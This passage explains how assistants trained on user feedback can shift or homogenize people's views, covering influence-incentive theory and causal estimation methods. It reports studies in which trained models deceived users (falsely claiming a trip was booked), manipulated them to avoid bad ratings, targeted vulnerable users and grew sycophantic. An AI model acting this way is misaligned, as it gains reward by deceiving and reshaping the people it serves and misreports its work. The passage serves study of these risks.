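The instructions probably contributed to this. They told the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs instead of summarizing them, which made it more like the learner that picks the popular option than the one that passes on opinions in proportion. They also told the agents that the authority was an expert and that they had to take an unambiguous stance. No new evidence arrived during the discussion. The simulation therefore shows that such a loop can eliminate disagreement among language models, but it doesn't show that people would respond the same way.

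For evidence about people, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had over about a year with a site offering access to ChatGPT. They used language models to extract concepts from the conversations, then measured the variety of these concepts, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If a feedback loop were narrowing people's ideas, the variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downward when a new version of the model, trained on newer human data, replaced an old one.

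Over time, the variety of value-related concepts fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the variety of all concepts fell in both groups. The results at version changes were more consistent. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three changes for which there were data. But at the last GPT-3.5 change, only two of six measures showed a statistically significant decline, and one of the others pointed upward.

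A further analysis of the most active 1 percent of users compared each person's conversations before and after version changes. All six measures pointed to less variety after a change, but the difference was statistically significant on only two of them, and not on the main measure (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they could not rule out every other explanation for the drops. A new version differs from the old one in more than the age of its training data. If it is better at programming, for example, people may ask it a narrower range of questions without having changed their minds about anything. The data show what people discussed with the model, not what they believed or wanted. Nobody has shown that the new versions learned from people the old versions had influenced, which a feedback loop would require. The researchers suggest randomized experiments,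 which companies that run chatbots are best placed to carry out.

### Models with different audiences

Retraining an assistant on people it has influenced tends to make them more alike when everyone uses the same assistant. With several assistants, the same loop could drive groups apart, even if nobody's opinions change. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cycle in which people choose a model that suits their politics, the model learns from their feedback and moves toward their views, and the difference between models then affects which one people choose.

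Evidence from real people supports the first step. In an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when researchers paid them for accurate answers. When participants chose again, 71 percent returned to a model they had preferred before.

The second step used synthetic feedback. Törnberg and colleagues trained two copies of the same model with direct preference optimization on 500 survey questions. One copy received feedback from simulated users who were 90 percent Democrats and 10 percent Republicans, and the other received feedback from a group with the reverse split. The researchers then gave both copies 160 new questions on which the parties differ widely.

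| Model | New questions on which the two copies chose different answers |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

These are averages over five training runs. In every run, the copy trained on mostly Democratic feedback chose answers that were, on average, more popular among Democrats than the other copy's answers. The Qwen copies also disagreed on about 40 percent of questions when the researchers removed the questions' whole subject area from training. For the other two models, this transfer to new subjects was weaker and its political direction was less consistent.

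The researchers designed the test to produce a strong effect. Each simulated Democrat preferred whichever available answer had the most support among Democrats in the survey, so none had an unusual opinion. The 90/10 split is also deliberately extreme. With gentler training, copies of Qwen disagreed on only 3.1 percent of questions, and copies of Mistral on 3.8 percent. Some disagreement may have come from chance, which the researchers didn't measure by training pairs of copies on feedback with the same political mix.

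They also tested whether combining feedback from both groups would keep the models in agreement. Using a smaller Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, they replaced a growing share of each copy's own feedback with feedback pooled from the whole survey population. Disagreement fell from 31.9 percent with no pooling to 16.9 percent with half the feedback pooled and 3.8 percent with all of it pooled. They ran each condition only once. Even with full pooling, the copies received separate random samples of users, so 3.8 percent is a rough guide to how much this small model varies by chance.

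Törnberg and colleagues simulated the whole cycle with 5,000 users and four models, each with a position from −1 (left) to 1 (right). Users tend to choose the model nearest to them. In each round, a model moves 5 percent of the way toward the average feedback of its users, while a pull toward the center shrinks its position by 1 percent. If its users' average stayed at 0.4, the model would settle at 0.33. With a pull of 5 percent, it would settle at 0.2.

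In the main version of the simulation, small initial differences between models grew, and the models mostly kept their original order from left to right. Assigning feedback to models at random or giving all models the same pooled feedback largely eliminated this growth. But this version assumed that users care a great deal about politics when they choose a model. Across the range of values that fit the experiment with real people, differences grew in some cases and shrank in others.

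The users in this simulation change which model they use but never their political views. This loop differs from the one in the town, and the two could operate together. Törnberg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would notice the differences this kind of training creates and choose a model because of them.

Pooling keeps models from drifting apart by training them all on the same people, but it can't correct an influence that those people share. If every resident of the town has been listening to an assistant that favors the more common answer, the pooled feedback will show 69 percent support for the full ban, and every model trained on it will learn that wrong number.

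## Why training on feedback can reward changing the person

The assistant in the town moved support for the full ban from 55 to 69 percent as a side effect of refitting the model to people's latest posts. It gained nothing from the shift, and this kind of drift can happen without a goal. Reinforcement learning is different because it rewards responses that get good reactions. If a response changes a person so that her later reactions are better, and training counts those reactions, then training also rewards changing her.

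Suppose one resident can't decide between the two bans. Whatever the assistant recommends, she sees the case for the other side, so she seldom clicks thumbs-up. Her neighbor is certain about the full ban and clicks thumbs-up whenever the assistant agrees with him. If the company trained the assistant to collect as many thumbs-ups as possible over a year, the assistant would score higher by making her as certain as he is and then agreeing with her, whether or not the company intended this.

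### A person whose scores can change

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process. It has a set of situations S, a set of actions A, a probability T(s′ | s, a) that action a in situation s leads to situation s′, and a reward R(s, a, s′) for each such step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of H steps. The function R stays the same throughout, so using it to represent a person's preferences means assuming that they never change.

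Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. They define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process as

M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩

where Θ is the set of states of mind the person can be in, and each state θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′). (In the last section θ stood for the model's adjustable numbers, but here it describes the person.) The probability of what happens next becomes T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), so an action can change the world, the person, or both.

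A state of mind includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning a reward function can't separate them. A new θ could reflect a new preference, a corrected mistake about the fumes, or a bad night's sleep. The definition also doesn't determine which policy is best. A person may score the same action differently in two states of mind, so the developer has to decide which state's scores to use.

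### Bob and the conspiracy content

In their main example, a system can show conspiracy content to a man called Bob or do nothing. Bob starts out disliking such content. Showing it to him makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his original state.

| Bob's state of mind | Score for showing the content | Score for doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | −100 | 10 |
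| Influenced | 100 | −100 |

Suppose each step is scored according to Bob's state of mind at that step. If the system always shows the content, it scores −100 the first time and 100 every time after that, for a total of 100H − 200 over H steps. If it never shows the content, it scores 10H. Always showing the content scores lower over one step (−100 against 10) and two steps (0 against 20), but higher over three (100 against 30). When there are three or more steps, the best policy is therefore to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist at the first opportunity.

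One objection is that this result follows only from the numbers chosen. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, perhaps his first score should be far enough below −100 to outweigh everything the later Bob might enjoy. Carroll and colleagues reply that this lets the original Bob choose his score to outweigh the later Bob's. The later Bob could then raise his own score in return, and the escalation would never end. They also point out that adding the scores assumes that 100 points from one state of mind are worth the same as 100 points from another, which is disputed.

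The developer could instead score every step according to Bob's initial or final state of mind. The totals over three steps, starting from the original Bob, are as follows.

| Whose preferences score the steps | Always show the content | Never show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bob's current ones at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Bob's initial ones | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's final ones | 300 | 30 |

Scoring by final preferences is the most permissive of influence. Influencing Bob scores higher even over a single step, 100 to 10, because the original Bob's objection never counts. The usual argument for final preferences, that people judge best in hindsight, fails if the system has shaped that hindsight.

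Each way of scoring resembles an existing training method. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning count clicks and other engagement as they happen, so they score by current preferences. An assistant trained on a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for each message would do the same. RLHF is closer to scoring by final preferences, since an annotator reads a whole response before judging it and may have changed her mind while reading. If we treat each word as a step, the response can flatter her, sound authoritative or hide something along the way, and she judges every step by the preferences she has at the end. Scoring by initial preferences corresponds to fitting a reward model once and then using it to train the assistant over long simulated conversations.

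These matches are approximate. Carroll and colleagues derive them by assuming, among other things, that the system can infer a person's state of mind from what it observes, and that people in the same state change in the same way. Real reward models mix the judgments of many people in many states of mind. This mixing makes the models' incentives harder to work out, but is no reason to think those incentives are harmless.

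### Why retraining can leave Bob locked in

Using Bob's initial preferences worked well in the table because he started out uninfluenced. If the developer instead fits the reward model after Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, showing him the content scores 100 each time and doing nothing scores −100. If Bob then loses interest on his own, the reward model still reflects his earlier preferences, so the best policy under it is to show him the content, despite his objections, until he becomes a conspiracy theorist again.

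Refitting the reward model every few months would not fix this, because the developer would be asking Bob what he wants after the system had spent those months keeping him a conspiracy theorist. He would ask for more of the same, and the new reward model would match the old one. Bob would have changed back if the system had left him alone for one step, but the policy never does. In the town, low support for the full ban could persist because residents gave the advice so much weight. Here the old state can also persist because the system scores higher by restoring it.

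Scoring by a person's initial preferences can also lead them into a life they no longer want. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that scored outcomes by this ambition would persuade him to take up poetry. He would then dislike the life and score each further step of it at −10, but the assistant would keep encouraging him to satisfy a wish he no longer had.

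### When influence pays

To say that a system influenced someone, we need to know how she would have changed without it. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy π with an inaction baseline, the policy π_noop that always does nothing. Writing ξ^θ for the sequence of states of mind she passes through, a policy influences her if

P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop)

A training objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person different from how she would otherwise have been. If even one best policy doesn't change her, there is no incentive, though training could still happen to find one that does. The definition includes changes that are a by-product of scoring well in some other way. It also includes good influence, such as an assistant telling a resident something true about the fumes.

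They prove a theorem about the simplest cases, in which there are two states of mind, nothing happens at random, and the person can't change back. If current preferences do the scoring, a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive, provided that

average score per step after the change − best average score per step without it > ε

for some positive ε. The reason is that the cost of changing her is limited, whereas the gain recurs at every later step. If the gain is g per step and the one-off cost is C, influence pays once gH is greater than C. In Bob's case g is 90 and C is 200, which gives the third step again. (Bob can change back, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover him, but the arithmetic is the same.)

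Even a small increase in positive feedback can reward changing the person if the learner's horizon is long enough. Suppose the undecided resident gives a thumbs-up in 70 percent of conversations and would give one in 80 percent if she were certain, but the learner loses five thumbs-ups while persuading her. The increase makes up for that loss after 50 conversations. A learner that counted only the next ten conversations would not try to persuade her.

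Changing a person can raise a system's score even if she wouldn't want the change either before or after it. Carroll and colleagues construct a case in which a person originally rates doing nothing at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates doing nothing at 25 and being influenced at 20, so she prefers to be left alone by the same margin in both states. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 15, while influencing her twice and then doing nothing scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system gains only because the influenced person rates both actions higher.

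### Why shorter planning is no general cure

Since influence often takes time to increase the reward, a developer might train the system to optimize only for the next reaction. This removes the incentive in Bob's case if his current preferences determine the score. It also prevents the system from learning any influence that takes several steps. But some influence increases the reward immediately and causes harm later, and the system can still learn it.

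Whether a system shows clickbait can depend on how far ahead it plans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader who trusts a site scores a clickbait story at 3 and proper news at 2, but scores everything there at 1 once clickbait has disappointed her. A system that plans for one visit shows her clickbait. Over five visits, starting with clickbait scores 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 and showing news every time scores 10, so a system that plans for all five shows her news and keeps her trust. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the approach worked. They also warn that a system that plans over months could learn how to make people use it compulsively, which a system planning for one visit could not. Changing the horizon may therefore replace one kind of influence with another.

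It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system is effectively planning. In 2016 YouTube chose videos one at a time, each time picking the one it predicted would lead to the longest viewing session. That length depends on everything the viewer sees afterward. Carroll and colleagues show that if a developer keeps retraining such predictions on the newest data, and they are accurate enough, the system ends up with the same policy as one trained to plan over the whole session. An assistant that chose each response by predicting whether the user would come back next month would also be short-sighted only in name.

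### What training for approval produces

An influence incentive concerns the best possible policy, which training may never find. To test whether it does, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ratings from users simulated by language models. This small model had behaved safely in nearly all their tests before the training. In each round, the researchers collected conversations and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, retrained the model on them, and used the new version for the next round. The conversations started from about 128,000 different prompts and covered four kinds of use.

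Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four, but only some of it involved changing anyone. When users wanted encouragement for a destructive habit or agreement with their politics, the model learned to satisfy a wish they already had. The case closest to Bob's was a set of conversations with people who were undecided about something, such as whether to try smoking. In the simulation, those who went ahead enjoyed it and then rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

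In another case, users wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see the failure. The model learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the false claims stopped, but the model began to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Someone who no longer wants to travel won't penalize the assistant for failing to book, so changing what users wanted avoided bad ratings and was also harder to detect.

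The model could also learn to treat users differently. When only 2 percent of the simulated users in the therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful encouragement, it learned to recognize them and behaved normally with the rest. Mixing in safety data did little to reduce the harm in those conversations, even when it made up three quarters of the training set, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. Similar behavior emerged in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. The models all date from 2024, and no real users took part. The experiments show that when users give feedback that rewards harmful behavior, a model can learn to find and exploit it, but these simulated users gave such feedback because the researchers had instructed them to.

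*Moloch's Bargain* tests a less contrived kind of approval. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two newer open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated readers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, chose between two versions of each message, and the researchers trained the models on the majority's choices. In one variant, the models also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results of that variant. (The paper's abstract pairs gains and harms from different models or training variants for sales and elections, so its figures there don't describe any single model.)

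| Task and model | Choices won against the untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

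False claims became more common in five of the six rows, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The increases varied widely, with false claims rising by about three messages in a thousand in Llama's sales pitches, while Qwen's false social media posts nearly tripled. Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so approval doesn't always favor falsehood. When real people compared sales pitches, they preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 choices, or 56 percent. This makes the gain in appeal more credible, but it doesn't show that the false claims produced it. The experiment also didn't let the readers change, so it shows approval rewarding some false beliefs about a product but can't show whether approval rewards a new preference.

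*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that real people approve of answers that change them. Participants discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Those who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. A learner trained on those ratings would become more flattering and so change more people in this way. But people may have rated the answers highly just because they enjoy hearing that they are right, in which case the change in their views is a side effect of pleasing them. To show that the change is itself rewarded, as it is with Bob, researchers would have to find that people who had become more certain of themselves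 later gave better ratings.

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 suggests that a developer can miss the problem even when testers notice signs of it. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its other evaluations looked good and the small number of users in trials seemed to like the update. None of the tests it used to decide on the release was specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI also acknowledged that users' feedback can favor more agreeable answers. This supports the first half of the argument, that approval can reward the wrong behavior. However, the company changed several things at once, and its account doesn't measure whether the update altered anyone's views.

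Ratings from hired annotators have a related weakness. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) points out that annotators compare the model's own outputs and the comparisons don't record their reasons, so training can reward a trait merely because it tends to appear in better outputs.

### Short exchanges and hired annotators

A developer might reply that most training is very different from Bob's case. Annotators score one response at a time and never become the assistant's users. If a resident grows more certain about the ban in March, that doesn't change any annotator's scores in April, so training doesn't reward the assistant for having persuaded her.

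When training works as this reply describes, the model gets no reward for accepting a bad reaction now in exchange for better ones from the same person later. That trade is what made influence worthwhile under Bob's current preferences. Using annotators also makes it harder to exploit individuals. As Williams and colleagues note, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general. The exception is when annotators chat with the model themselves, because the conversation then reveals something about them.

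It doesn't exclude influence within a single response. An annotator who comes to believe a claim while reading it will score the response as someone who believes it, and this takes only one step. A model can learn from such judgments to sound more convincing than its evidence warrants, then write the same way to a resident asking about the main street. Williams and colleagues got all their results from conversations in which the model replied only once or twice.

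A reward model fitted to annotators' judgments can also reward changing the user if training runs over several turns of conversation. If the model gives high scores to warm exchanges with grateful users, the assistant scores higher by making the user more grateful, even though the annotators haven't changed. Scoring by a fixed set of preferences went wrong for Derek in the same way.

The reply also covers only part of current practice, since developers may train on users' ratings and conversations too. Someone who rates a response late in a conversation has already been talking to the assistant, and a year of using it can affect every rating a person gives. How much this matters depends on whether training credits earlier responses for later ratings, and developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to know.

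The limits of current training methods may offer some protection for now. When Williams and colleagues tried training over as many as ten steps, training became unstable, and the model did not become much more harmful than with one or two. They expect this protection to weaken as the methods improve. To be safe, a developer could choose not to score anything that happens after a response, but she would then learn nothing from a resident who comes back a month later to complain that the advice was bad.

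## Estimating what people would prefer without the learner's influence

After many rounds of retraining, 69.3 percent of the town's posts favor the full ban, and the developer wants to recover the original 55 percent. That number is a counterfactual, the share of residents who would have expressed support if the learner had not acted. Suppose Y(1) is what a resident says with the assistant in town, and Y(0) is what the same resident would have said without it. The assistant's effect on that resident is Y(1) − Y(0), but the developer sees only Y(1). She has to estimate the average of Y(0) from other people, earlier times or a model of how opinions change.

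"Had the learner not acted" could mean that the company cut off one resident's assistant or that it never released the assistant to anyone. A resident who alone lost access would still hear the assistant's advice from her friends, and if she lost access only last month, she may still hold opinions she took from it last year. The target here is what residents would prefer if the company had never released the assistant. Neighbors would still influence one another in that case, and some people would still say things they don't mean.

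The feedback loop can be drawn as arrows from causes to effects. One arrow runs from the model's answers to residents' preferences, another from those preferences to what residents write, and a third from what they write to the next model. Other causes come from outside the loop, such as an accident on the street or another company's assistant. A resident's preference also affects what she asks, so another arrow runs from her preference to the answers she gets later. The developer wants to know what residents would write if the arrow from answers to preferences were removed and nothing else were changed.

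### Comparing people with and without the assistant

The simplest estimate comes from posts written before the release. It is right if nothing else would have changed opinion since. If an accident would have raised support to 60 percent anyway, the assistant's effect is 9.3 points, but a developer relying on the old posts would put it at 14.3. She could correct for this by comparing the town with a similar one that has no assistant, provided that opinion in both would otherwise have changed by the same amount. She also can't learn from old posts what residents would think of options proposed since, so the posts become less useful every year.

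The developer can also record what the assistant tells each resident and compare residents who received different advice. The comparison is fair only if those residents would have held the same opinions without the advice, after the developer adjusts for what else she knows about them. Suppose the assistant influences nobody but tends to agree with whoever is asking. In a town of 100 with 55 supporters of the full ban, it recommends the ban to 80 percent of supporters and 20 percent of the others. Then 53 residents hear advice in favor of the ban, and 44 of them (83 percent) support it. Of the other 47, 11 (23 percent) support it. Support differs by 60 points between the two groups, even though the assistant changed nobody's opinion.

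Random assignment removes this problem. The company could withhold the assistant from a small, randomly chosen group of residents. If they report 0.55 while everyone else reports 0.693, the estimated effect is 0.143, which is correct.

This assumes that the assistant doesn't reach the unexposed group by another route. Suppose they give a weight of 0.2 to friends who use it. They will then report

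0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.693 = 0.579

and the estimated effect falls to 0.114. The figure of 0.579 is a correct answer to the question of what residents would say if they alone lost access, but it overstates support in a town without the assistant. Knowing the weight, the developer could divide 0.114 by 0.8 and get back to 0.143. Working it out from posts runs into the reflection problem, though. She would do better to withhold the assistant from whole streets, so that most of an unexposed resident's friends are unexposed too. If that cut the weight on exposed friends to 0.05, the group would report 0.557.

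Using an unexposed group for comparison also has practical difficulties. Some people in that group may use a competitor's assistant. Both groups must be large if the effect is small, since a standard error of half a percentage point requires about 20,000 people in each. Withholding the assistant from whole streets requires even more people, because neighbors' answers are not independent.

A company that doesn't want to withhold the assistant could randomly vary what it recommends. In the town, residents give half the weight to its advice, so 77.5 percent would choose the full ban after advice in its favor and 27.5 percent after advice against it. The 50-point difference measures the effect of changing the recommendation, but not what residents would choose without one. If nobody does the opposite of what the assistant recommends, 27.5 percent choose the full ban either way, 22.5 percent choose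 the weekend ban either way, and half follow the advice. Without advice, the followers might have split 55 to 45 or 30 to 70 between the full ban and the weekend ban, and the data would be identical. Support for the full ban in a town without the assistant could therefore be anywhere from 27.5 to 77.5 percent. More randomly varied advice wouldn't narrow this range, but data from a group that received no advice would.

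Sometimes a company can't control who uses the assistant but can influence it. It might offer a free month to randomly chosen households. The offer is then an instrumental variable, something that changes exposure and affects opinions only by changing exposure. Suppose 70 percent of households with the offer use the assistant and 30 percent of the others do, and support for the full ban is 65.0 percent in the first group and 59.3 percent in the second. The estimated effect of using the assistant is

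(65.0 − 59.3) / (0.70 − 0.30) = 14.3 points

because a 40-point difference in use produced the 5.7-point difference in support. This is the effect on people who used the assistant because of the offer, and it may differ among enthusiasts who would have paid. The estimate would also be wrong if the letter carried a cheerful picture of a car-free street, or if households that got the offer talked to households that didn't.

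### What causal methods for preference learning correct

Researchers have begun to apply this kind of reasoning to the training of language models, mostly to account for how people's preferences affect what they read. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) considers data in which each person reads a text and gives it a number, such as a rating. People who use hate speech are more likely to read hateful posts and to rate them highly, so a model trained on those ratings could learn that hateful posts please readers in general.

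Their remedy is to use data from experiments or crowdsourcing sites that assign texts to readers at random. To estimate how readers would respond to a new model, they average

(probability that the new model writes the text / probability that the experiment assigned it) × reader's response

over the readers in the experiment. If the experiment assigned a text to one reader in four and the new model would write it half the time, that text's ratings count double. A second version of the method adds a model that predicts responses to other texts, which can learn from data without random assignment. Its estimate remains correct on average if either the assignment probabilities or the predictions are right.

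Lin and colleagues tested an extreme form of confounding by reversing every rating in the predictor's training data. A method that relied on the predictor alone got significantly worse, but the combined method did not. The size of the difference is uncertain because GPT-4 judged the results, on a task where human judges agreed with one another only slightly more than they would by chance.

The method doesn't address influence by the learner. It assumes that a reader's response doesn't depend on the texts other people received, which rules out influence between neighbors. It also measures how readers respond at the time of the experiment, whatever influenced them earlier. If the company paid randomly chosen residents to rate randomly assigned essays about the street, 69.3 percent would still prefer the full ban, because the assistant had already influenced them.

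Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, set out conditions under which comparisons reveal what people would prefer among responses they haven't seen. A person's recorded choice must be the one she would make whenever she faced that comparison. No unmeasured factor may affect both which comparison she sees and which response she prefers. Every comparison must also have some chance of appearing. This condition is called positivity, or overlap when it must hold for each kind of user.

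Ordinary use of an assistant tends to violate these conditions because users write their own prompts. In one example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A learner that has no information about which users are experts may infer that jargon makes an answer better.

One study tested this problem with a public dataset that has separate sets of prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness. When each kind of judge saw only the matching kind of prompt, reward models predicted choices well on those prompts. When the researchers switched the prompts, accuracy fell to just below 55 percent (guessing would give 50 percent). Mixing the prompts during training helped. A model that learned to ignore which kind of judge a prompt came from also helped, but only if the two kinds of judge had seen some of the same kinds of prompts. The researchers told the models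 what each judge was looking for, which a developer usually doesn't know, and the judgments on switched prompts were synthetic.

A similar problem arises when two qualities of a response usually occur together. In another experiment, the true score depended on truthfulness and on following instructions. A reward model trained on data where the two had a correlation of 0.6 was right 67.8 percent of the time on similar data and 59.7 percent of the time when the correlation was negative. The training correlation was realistic, since the correlation in the full dataset was 0.63. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying the features of responses when collecting data, rather than relying on whatever comparisons users generate.

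The framework assumes each person's potential choices are fixed, so it doesn't cover a learner that changes them. A developer could extend it by recording each user's past exposure to the assistant and treating that exposure as another confounder. But overlap would then require ratings from people with no exposure, so the developer would again need to find an unexposed group.

Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026) review the wider field in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* and mention one instrumental-variable method for removing confounding from preference data. They note that models, users and tasks change together over time, but they don't offer a way to separate out the learner's influence on what users prefer.

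Their review does recommend two tools that would help the developer in the town. Partial identification means reporting the range of answers that the data allow, such as 27.5 to 77.5 percent. Sensitivity analysis means checking how much a conclusion depends on an unverifiable assumption. Suppose the unexposed group reports 0.579 and the developer knows only that their weight on exposed friends is between 0 and 0.3. The assistant's effect is then between 0.114 and 0.163, so support without it would have been between 53 and 58 percent. She can conclude that a majority would have wanted the full ban, though not exactly how many people.

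### Comparing votes by time

Influence among voters is somewhat easier to reduce, because a website records when each comment appeared. The Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (2023) contains about 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments from 18 communities. A comment counts as preferred only if it has the higher score and appeared no earlier than the other. If a comment from 9 a.m. has 40 points and one from 11 a.m. has 60, the later comment is preferred. If the scores are reversed, the dataset excludes the pair, because the earlier comment's higher score could be due to having had more time to collect votes.

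This partially corrects for herding, the tendency of voters to follow earlier votes. A reply in the dataset's discussion thread, *Is sorting method considered during data collection?*, explains that the winning comment must have overcome its rival's advantage at some point, even if it later benefited from the same advantage. It concedes that early voters count for more, since they determine which comment gets that advantage.

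In the experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, which covered 101,281 comments over five months, a single false up-vote made further positive ratings 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average, according to MIT News. A 25 percent boost could lift a later comment from 8 points to 10, past an earlier one with 9, and the dataset would record the wrong winner. The dataset's makers suggest keeping only pairs in which the winner has more than twice the other's score. An average boost from one false vote couldn't create such a lead by itself.

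They warn that the scores may not match what people would choose if they voted separately, and that nobody knows whether herding changes voters' preferences temporarily or permanently. Comparing by time also can't remove influence that affects both comments equally. If an assistant had taught readers to like long answers, the longer comment would have an advantage no matter when it was posted. This dataset mostly avoids that problem because all its posts date from before 2023, but a dataset built the same way from this year's posts wouldn't have that protection.

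### Simulating a world without the system

When there is no unexposed group, a developer can try to predict how one would have behaved. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this in systems that choose which items to show people.

The researchers start from records of what each user saw and chose. A neural network takes a user's history and estimates her current preferences, and a formula converts those preferences into the probability of each choice. Training adjusts the network until it predicts the choices users made. The researchers can then simulate a recommender that nobody has used yet. They let it show items to a simulated user, draw a choice from the model, add that choice to the user's history, and repeat.

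For the inaction baseline, they simulate a recommender that shows items at random, and they call the resulting changes in users' preferences natural preference shifts. When they train a new recommender, they score each item it chooses by the user's preferences at that moment, by her initial preferences, and by the preferences she would have had under the random recommender. A recommender that changes people's tastes and then satisfies the new ones does well on the first score and badly on the other two.

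They tested this on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. The table compares recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, all scored using those true preferences.

| Whose preferences score the items | Trained for engagement only | Trained on all three scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user's current ones | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Her initial ones | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Those she would have had under random items | −1.09 | 4.57 |
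| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The second recommender's higher sum is unsurprising, since it was trained to increase that sum. The rows are more informative because they show that the items the first recommender got users to choose had no value according to users' initial preferences. The second recommender avoided this but got about 30 percent less engagement.

Those recommenders were trained on the true simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues trained one on the fitted model instead, its sum was 15.52, almost as good. But the fitted model overestimated the results of the recommender trained for engagement. It put that recommender's sum at 8.91 (the true value was 6.33) and its score under random-item preferences at 2.05 (the true value was −1.09). It still ranked the two recommenders correctly. It is unknown whether it would also do this with real people, because the researchers designed the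 simulated users to be easier to please once they had certain preferences, and assumed that the formula linking preferences to choices was nearly right.

In the town, an estimate of support for the full ban without the assistant's influence can depend heavily on the fitted model. At the stable point, the assistant recommends the ban 83.6 percent of the time and 69.3 percent of residents choose it. To work out how many would choose it without the assistant, the developer needs to know how much weight residents give its advice.

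| Weight in the fitted model | Estimated support without the assistant |
| --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 59.8% |
| 0.5 (the true weight) | 55.0% |
| 0.6 | 47.9% |

All three models fit the settled data perfectly. An error of 0.1 in the weight is enough to turn a majority for the full ban into a minority. The developer would need data from before the loop settled, or an experiment, to tell which model is right.

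A random recommender is also not quite the same as no recommender. If most available items favor the full ban, random recommendations will push people toward it. For an assistant that writes text, it isn't obvious what random output would be, so a developer would have to simulate silence instead. The method also penalizes good influence along with bad. Carroll and colleagues accept this for the sake of caution, since they can't list every harmless change.

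### A goal that the learner cannot change

A penalty reduces the learner's incentive to change people but doesn't remove it. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) ask when a system that is still learning its goal has nothing to gain by affecting what it learns.

In one example, a child chooses between banking and medicine by asking a parent. Whichever parent the child asks first settles the goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father would say doctor, the child can choose the easier goal by asking the mother. A learning process is riggable if the system can push the expected goal in a direction it chooses, as the child can here.

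Now suppose each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other. The expected goal is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But the choice of parent determines the goal whenever the two would disagree. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one only reveals a fact that was already settled. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable.

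Any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. The designer picks a default way of behaving, and the system's goal is whatever it would have learned by following that default. For example, a system told to maximize whatever reward someone writes in an envelope in the next hour could write its own instruction. If its goal is instead what would have been written had nobody turned it on, it gains nothing by writing in the envelope.

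They tested this in a small grid world where each step carried a penalty of 0.1. The default was to go to the mother, so her answer counted as correct.

| What the parents would say | Value achieved by the ordinary learner | Value achieved by the counterfactual learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say doctor | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | 2.45 | 5.0 |

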